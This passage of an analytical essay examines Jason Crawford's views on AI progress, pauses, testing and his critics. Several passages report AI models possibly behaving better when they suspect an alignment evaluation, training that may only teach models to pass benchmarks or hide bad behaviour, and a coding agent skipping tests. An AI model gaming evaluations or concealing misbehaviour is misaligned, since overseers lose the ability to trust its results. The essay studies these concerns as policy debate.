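In the February 20, 2026 edition of his links digest, a regular roundup of news and comments, Crawford covered a New York bill that fits neither model. It would require real estate brokers who use AI to assess its impact every year. He quoted Dean Ball's objection that such rules burden the users of AI instead of its developers and discourage people from experimenting. In 2023, Crawford had asked who may release an AI system. Lawmakers can also slow AI down by regulating its use, and brokers' assessments do nothing to make the underlying AI model safer.

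Crawford has written repeatedly about self-driving cars. In a 2025 post he reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had reduced crashes and injuries by 80 to 90 percent. If any other measure achieved this, he wrote, safety advocates would demand it immediately, even at a high cost. One item in *Links and short notes, 2025-12-19* (Crawford, 2025) is headed "Self-driving cars are a public health imperative".

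In his February 2026 digest, Crawford discussed a Waymo car that hit a child. The child had stepped out from behind an SUV into the path of the car, which was traveling at 17 miles per hour. The car braked hard and hit the child at 6 miles per hour, causing minor injuries. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14. Crawford pointed out that the potential for injury rises roughly with the square of speed, so the faster collision would have done more than five times the damage. He added that the details could still change this assessment and that people should wait for the investigation.

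Introducing self-driving cars in small steps works because one crash harms only a few people, investigators can reconstruct it, and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. AI models are harder to introduce this way because a developer can release a model to millions of people at once, and there is no human accident rate to compare with the worst things it might do.

### The feedback model of growth

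Delay does more harm if progress compounds, as Crawford believes it does. In The Roots of Progress' *The Flywheel* (April 2025), he argued that economic growth improves the means of further growth. A richer society can spend more on research, which produces better technology, which makes the society richer still. Better instruments advance science, and better transport creates larger markets, which justify more investment.

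The threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk, shows how these causes work together. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, but farmers did not widely adopt the machine until the 1800s. By then, shops that built steam engines had the tools to make precise parts, and railroads could deliver the finished machines.

If growth feeds on itself in this way, its rate should rise over time. Crawford estimates that the world economy grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and several percent in the industrial age. He admits that the evidence for the early periods is scant, but he uses a calculation by the economist Paul Romer to show that growth must once have been slower. If income per person was $40,000 in the year 2000 and had always grown by 2 percent a year, it would have been a hundredth of a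 cent in the year 1000, which is too little to live on.

In the simplest model that fits the data, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If *Y* is output and *a* is a constant, the growth rate is *aY*, so output increases by *aY*² a year. Output would then become infinite at a finite date. Crawford notes that this is impossible, so growth must eventually reach some limit.

The model also fits recent American history badly. In May 2025 Crawford wrote on The Roots of Progress that he had once doubted claims of stagnation but come to accept that US progress has slowed. He cited the economist Robert Gordon's estimates that total factor productivity, the part of growth that economists usually credit to technology, rose by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.5 percent a year since, except for a faster decade after 1994.

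In Crawford's theory, AI is a possible way out of the slowdown. In "The Unlimited Horizon", he called it the best candidate for starting a fourth age, with growth of more than 10 percent a year. Just as engines automated physical work, AI could automate mental work, including the research that drives growth. Production might then depend only on technology and capital, not on the size of the workforce. He calculated that by about 2037 the United States could have computing power equal to 100 human brains for each person. He still expected the change to take decades in most industries, because people would have to adapt AI to each use.

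Three ages are a small sample for predicting a fourth. Faster research would speed up both safeguards and new dangers, and the model doesn't imply that the safeguards would come first.

### People as managers

Crawford expects people to move into management as AI takes over their tasks, a forecast he first published in January 2025 and expanded that July. A programmer will lead a team of AI agents, and a writer will edit the work of virtual journalists. When AI can also do those jobs, many more people will run companies. When it can run companies too, people will act as a board of directors for the whole economy, setting goals and judging results.

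"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, warns that AI may come to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. Crawford took this warning seriously but replied that AI can also help people keep up, by summarizing information and checking other AI systems. He added that people must act as managers, questioning the advice they get, verifying facts, ordering audits and replacing models that perform badly. He does not regard this future as inevitable.

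Crawford tested the first step himself and described the result in "As we may vibe" (March 4, 2026). In early 2025 he had used AI to help write a short program that charted his workouts, but he directed the coding in detail. A year later he could describe what he wanted and leave the coding to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In six weeks he made a to-do app, a program that monitors RPI's websites and an arithmetic game for his daughter.

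Crawford had to manage the agents closely. He offered to write a specification for his first app, but Claude told him this was too much process. The app then developed bugs, and he found that Claude had not been writing automated tests, a basic part of software development. He taught the agents better practices, and with three or four of them working at once, he spent all his time reviewing their work and deciding what came next. He says he could do this only because he had spent almost twenty years in technology, and that people without that experience would struggle to make an app of any significant size. He expected teams of agents to take over most of these duties within a year or so.

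This supports his forecast for experienced people but fits less well with his claim in "The Unlimited Horizon" that running a company will take less skill. His own profession has been slower to change. In June 2026 he wrote that he used AI for research and fact-checking but never for drafting, because its prose was not good enough and he learns by writing.

The essay compares coding agents to junior engineers fresh out of college, which raises a problem for beginners. If companies give junior work to agents, graduates lose the jobs in which people like Crawford learned to judge that work. Hiring of beginners would therefore test the forecast better than a veteran's hobby projects. Labor's share of national income would test the final stage of the forecast, in which people live as owners. If production depends on capital alone, its income goes to those who own the capital, and people who own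 none receive none of it.

### How his view has changed

In March 2023, Crawford wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet agents that pursued goals, but he was sure that people would build such agents, and three years later he was supervising several. His writing has become more specific about what AI can do and how it might fail, but he is no less worried about misalignment.

His February 2026 digest gives the best evidence of this. Anthropic researchers had suggested that failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Crawford had made a similar comparison with buggy software in 2023, and he agreed that people had underrated such accidents. But he doubted that the finding would hold as AI improved, because developers were quickly making AI more coherent, and a more coherent system can pursue a wrong goal more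 effectively. He concluded that the classic misalignment scenario was no less worrying than before.

The digest also includes remarks by Chris Painter, who works on preparing for very capable AI and wrote that "we are not prepared", and by Séb Krier, who called for better cybersecurity and pandemic defenses. Crawford did not comment on either, but he endorsed a remark by Vitalik Buterin, who wanted programs that come with a mathematical proof of their security. Crawford and Buterin both think AI is making ordinary code almost free, and that the next challenge is to make it secure.

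## Where critics and rival movements disagree with Crawford

Most of Crawford's critics agree with him that AI could do great good and that it is risky. They disagree with him about whether people would survive their mistakes long enough to learn from them, whether stopping development can be a solution, and who should decide which technologies come first. Many of these critics are effective altruists or people who want to pause AI. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) also disagree with him, but because they want AI as fast as possible and oppose most restraint.

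### Learning from AI failures

A reader who replied to Crawford's 2023 plea for solutionism distinguished optimistic solutionists from pessimistic ones. Optimists think safety is easy, almost any serious attempt will work, and mistakes do little damage, so people can proceed by trial and error. Pessimists think safe AI is possible but very hard. They expect the first ten ideas to fail for complicated reasons, and they believe that no simple test can show that a system is safe and that one mistake anywhere could doom humanity. The reader took the pessimistic view and suggested that people might have to halt AI until they know how to build it safely, or let one careful institution go slowly and ban anyone faster.

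Both people fit Crawford's definition of a solutionist, since both acknowledge the problem and look for a solution, so solutionism alone cannot determine how fast to go. The reader made the same point with Crawford's favorite case, nitrogen fertilizer. Whether chemists could make the fertilizer in time depended on the chemistry. If the process had been harder to find, people would have had to ration nitrogen while researchers in a large, well-funded program searched for an answer.

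*The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* is a 2024 exchange of letters between Crawford and Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*. Crawford said that people in the progress movement tend to invoke "Knightian uncertainty", meaning there are too many unknowns to put a probability on an outcome, and often refuse to give a "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Collier agreed that such figures create a false sense of rigor and lump together very different outcomes, from extinction to a comfortable life under AI rule. But she denied that the question is unknowable. Most arguments about AI risk start from existing systems and ask how they might perform over the next few years or decades. Someone who rejects all such forecasts would have to consider rapid transformation and centuries of business as usual equally open possibilities,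 and Collier did not.

Collier's argument is stronger here. If nobody can estimate the chance of a fatal error, nobody can say that it is small, so Knightian uncertainty supports going ahead no more than it supports stopping. To favor going ahead, Crawford must also judge that the early failures will be survivable. He comes close to saying so when he calls very sudden AI takeoff highly speculative.

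Crawford had already tried to identify the disagreement in 2021, when he posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* on the EA Forum ("XR" stands for existential risk). He compared humanity to passengers in a car. Both movements think the trip is good and would like to go faster, as long as the car doesn't crash. People worried about existential risk want better steering before anyone accelerates, while progress advocates think the car is already slowing down and treat steering as secondary.

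One respondent ran a small simulation in which each large human project gets a quality score *Q*, drawn from a bell curve. A good project is worth *Q*³, but a bad one does harm equal to the seventh power of its score, because destroying the world may be easier than improving it. The projects did slight net harm when average quality was 0.6 standard deviations above zero, and slight net good when it was 0.7. The respondent made up the numbers, but the exercise shows how people can agree that most technology is good and still disagree about speeding it up. The total depends heavily on a few very bad projects, and history offers little guidance on how common they are.

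Crawford's practical answer is testing. He told Collier that he thinks of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, as something like Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers' organization that tested electrical goods.

UL's staff could buy a toaster in a shop, but METR depends on what a developer lets it see. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their conclusion therefore has to be reassessed whenever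 the models improve.

METR had far more access for a second study, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than UL's customers had to trust UL's, because anyone could repeat a fire test on a cheap toaster.

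The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different weakness in the comparison. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that the model behaved better as a result. But a model, unlike a toaster, could behave better when it suspects a test, which makes a good result weaker evidence about how it will behave in use.

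AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that talk of "auditing" companies is premature while they make few claims an auditor could check.

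Crawford can reply that UL also had to invent its tests. He told Collier that people underrate how much dedicated technical work safety takes, and he recommended a 1923 history of UL to anyone in AI safety who wanted encouragement. Recent events partly support him. Cotra writes that after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The companies survived their failures and changed what they did, as builders and insurers did after fires.

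Nobody could learn from the disaster pessimists fear most, so evidence has to come from smaller failures like these. A pessimist should become more hopeful if independent testers with full access correctly predicted how several generations of models would behave in use, and if fixes made after one incident still worked on more capable models. Crawford should become less confident if a model passed every test and then did serious harm, or if training that seemed to remove bad behavior had only taught models to hide it.

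### Pausing AI

Pause advocates argue that solving the problem may take more time than the current pace allows. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains the position of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. He does not believe people are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. He says making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

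Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for a slower pace but considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he does not want to give up its benefits. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimated how much time various measures would gain:

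| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all developers | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic has agreed to try | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively |
| Starting one large training run 6 weeks late while other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

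These are medians with wide uncertainty, from a model built by people who favor a pause. Still, both sides should accept the point in the last row, that delaying one activity gains little time if researchers can carry on with everything else.

Crawford's objection is partly about power. In the dialogue with Collier, he opposed licenses for AI chips, computing clusters or training runs, and "a draconian global tracking regime" to enforce them. He also thinks delay does great harm. In his 2021 post, he supposed that faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, and wrote that failing to do so would be a global catastrophe or close to one.

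Effective altruists often answer such arguments with a 2003 calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the aim is to maximize the number of worthwhile lives over the whole future, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the future is so long. Crawford asked whether a cut of 0.001 percentage points would then justify waiting 10,000 years. He thought this looked like a "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies any sacrifice. One respondent accepted the trade in the abstract but doubted that anyone could recognize such a small reduction in risk. Another said he would not accept arbitrarily large sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk.

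Crawford suspected that the disagreement was really about whose lives count. He was more sympathetic to a "person-affecting" view, in which what matters is how particular people fare, not how many people come to exist. He leaned toward speed because people alive now will die waiting for better medicine, though he said his view might change if people were already immortal. He told Collier that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He calls his morality a kind of enlightened egoism and wants progress for himself and everyone he cares about, now or in the future.

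But the case for caution can rest on people alive today, without counting Bostrom's future billions. One respondent guessed that the AI safety community as a whole could reduce existential risk by about three percentage points. If the catastrophe were human extinction, that would save about 240 million of the people now alive, on average. Another argued that, per unit of effort, work on AI and biological risks helps even people alive today more than the progress movement's program does. Neither wanted progress in general to stop. Several respondents said only that the world already spends heavily on research and very little on existential risk, so an extra dollar does more good if it goes to reducing existential risk.

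Crawford has also accepted pauses in principle, writing in the same post that a short moratorium sometimes makes sense while people work out a safety problem, as had happened once or twice in genetics. His later praise for the Asilomar moratorium on some DNA experiments commits him to the same position on AI, unless he can say why AI is different. That moratorium was brief and narrow, and it ended once the biologists had safety procedures. By this standard, he should support a halt of several months in one kind of AI training while developers repair a known weakness, but he can still oppose a halt that lasts until someone proves AI safe. He has also endorsed "something like responsible scaling policies", in which a developer says in advance which capabilities it could not yet handle safely. If the developer keeps its word, it stops when it reaches those capabilities.

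The biologists at Asilomar acted voluntarily, which AI companies may find impossible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not demand that the tools be used yet. In September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day with Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic".

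Competitors who distrust each other will probably not stop unless they can check on one another, which may require the kind of tracking Crawford rejects. He could either support limited monitoring of the few companies at the frontier or conclude that Asilomar is a poor precedent for AI. He might find monitoring easier to accept on the terms of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), whose subtitle claims that slow AI is smooth AI and smooth AI is fast AI.

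Crawford also fears that officials who impose a restriction will only ever tighten it. Parekh describes a brief test of this fear. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, then restricted OpenAI's. The first measure ended, but it had stopped only sales, not research. A better test would be a pause in development to complete a stated task. If the pause ended when researchers finished, Crawford would have less reason to think that temporary halts become permanent. Pause advocates should reconsider if the pause produced no useful safety work, or if development moved to less careful countries or companies.

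### Steering technology

Public arguments about progress often treat it as a single quantity. *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere*, in The New Atlantis, compares two examples, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants more progress, and the writer Paul Kingsnorth, a critic of industrial civilization who wants less. Crawford told Collier that there is no single dial for progress and that people can and should steer which technologies they create.

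Collier described what effective altruists call differential technological development, an idea Bostrom introduced. The idea is that people who cannot stop technology can still try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. She emphasized that this mostly means building things. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist, works on security for machines that make DNA, on detecting viruses in wastewater, and on ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air.

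Crawford supports all of these, but he doubts that people can usually tell in advance which technologies will be beneficial. When Bostrom introduced the idea, he thought people might need advanced AI first, to protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Today most people who worry about such risks would reverse the order. Crawford said he heard many people advocate steering in the abstract but few analyze what to do in a specific field. He thought that without that analysis, the idea soon becomes a general call to slow down, and he believed this was happening in AI.

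Supporters of e/acc would let markets steer technological progress. A popular e/acc account quoted in Mother Jones called charity a waste and told people to invest in inspiring startups, because a company can sustain itself and grow. Andreessen likewise considers innovation in a market system inherently philanthropic. The best argument for e/acc is about power. In *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism) vs EA (Effective Altruism)*, Kacher says that effective altruists trust institutions and expert gatekeepers too much when they reason that, because AI is dangerous, only the most responsible people should build it, under strong oversight. Kacher thinks this ignores the record of centralized power.

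Crawford replied to e/acc in late 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, on his Roots of Progress blog, he praised the movement's ambition but found little in it beyond "memes and vibes". He argued that builders need a philosophy because they face hard questions about risk and governance, and that a frightened public will never accept a cavalier approach. Above all, he argued, a good future is one in which people do not die in random catastrophes. The essay opened with harsh remarks about effective altruism, but he later added that it was not a case against that movement and that he might have misread the events at OpenAI.

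This is a good answer to recklessness but only a partial answer to Kacher. Crawford shares the fear of gatekeepers. He told Collier that effective altruists tend to be technocratic, while the progress movement prefers to let many people try things and see what works, in the spirit of the economist Friedrich Hayek. Unlike e/acc, he thinks this process needs deliberate safety work, which markets do not always pay for.

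Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tries to combine the two in d/acc. He favors defenses such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, preferably in versions that do not put one government or company in control. Crawford spoke at d/acc Day in 2025, and his own list of useful work is similar. But d/acc has a general rule, to favor defense and spread power, while Crawford prefers to judge each field on its details. His caution is reasonable, because many tools can serve both attackers and defenders, such as a program that finds security flaws, which helps whichever side runs it first.

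Buterin is also more willing than Crawford to plan for an emergency stop. In a January 2025 essay, he favored starting with legal liability and suggested that, if this proved too weak, controls on industrial-scale AI hardware could cut the world's available computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two. Crawford's objection to licensing and tracking chips seems to rule out such a plan. The movement closest to his own therefore takes the possibility of an unsurvivable failure more seriously in its policies than he does.

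None of these positions gives the public much of a role. Yulu Pi argued in 2025 that technical framings of AI safety neglect power and the public's voice. This criticism applies only partly to Crawford, who rejects techno-solutionism, counts laws and liability among the remedies, and worries about government surveillance. Yet he usually treats public opinion as something to improve. He told Collier that he thinks about it a lot because he considers hostility to progress a major cause of stagnation, and he wants schools, journalists and films to teach people to value industrial civilization. In the 2021 car metaphor, people who want to slow down or turn around are passengers who might run the car off the road.

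Collier offered a kinder explanation of their fear. Electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly date from the 1880s to the 1930s, when people's lives were changing faster than ever before and many were anxious. She attributes the confidence of the 1950s to stability. If she is right, teaching people about progress will not remove their fear while change is fast, and some of them will want a say in what companies build. Markets give people a say only as customers, but someone who never buys a product may still lose a job to it or be harmed when it fails.

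Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Crawford calls himself a techno-humanist, but RPI has accepted OpenAI's money for an essay series, so Williams's worry about independence applies to Crawford's institute too.

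The dispute over steering is easier to test than the others, because people can record their predictions. Advocates of d/acc could publish a list of technologies they expect to favor defense and check it ten years later. If they were mostly right, Crawford should accept more steering by general rules. If attackers had gained as much as defenders, d/acc's supporters should trust those rules less. Germ-killing ultraviolet light could help test e/acc. Collier wanted it as a defense against engineered pandemics, and she expected the progress movement to like it because colds and flu make workers less productive. She recalled that Crawford tweeted exactly that argument two days later. If companies widely install the lamps for that reason, without subsidies or rules, markets will have supplied protection against a rare disaster as a by-product of everyday demand. Many other safeguards, such as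 monitoring wastewater for unknown viruses, have no everyday customers, and a supporter of e/acc would have to show who will pay for them.
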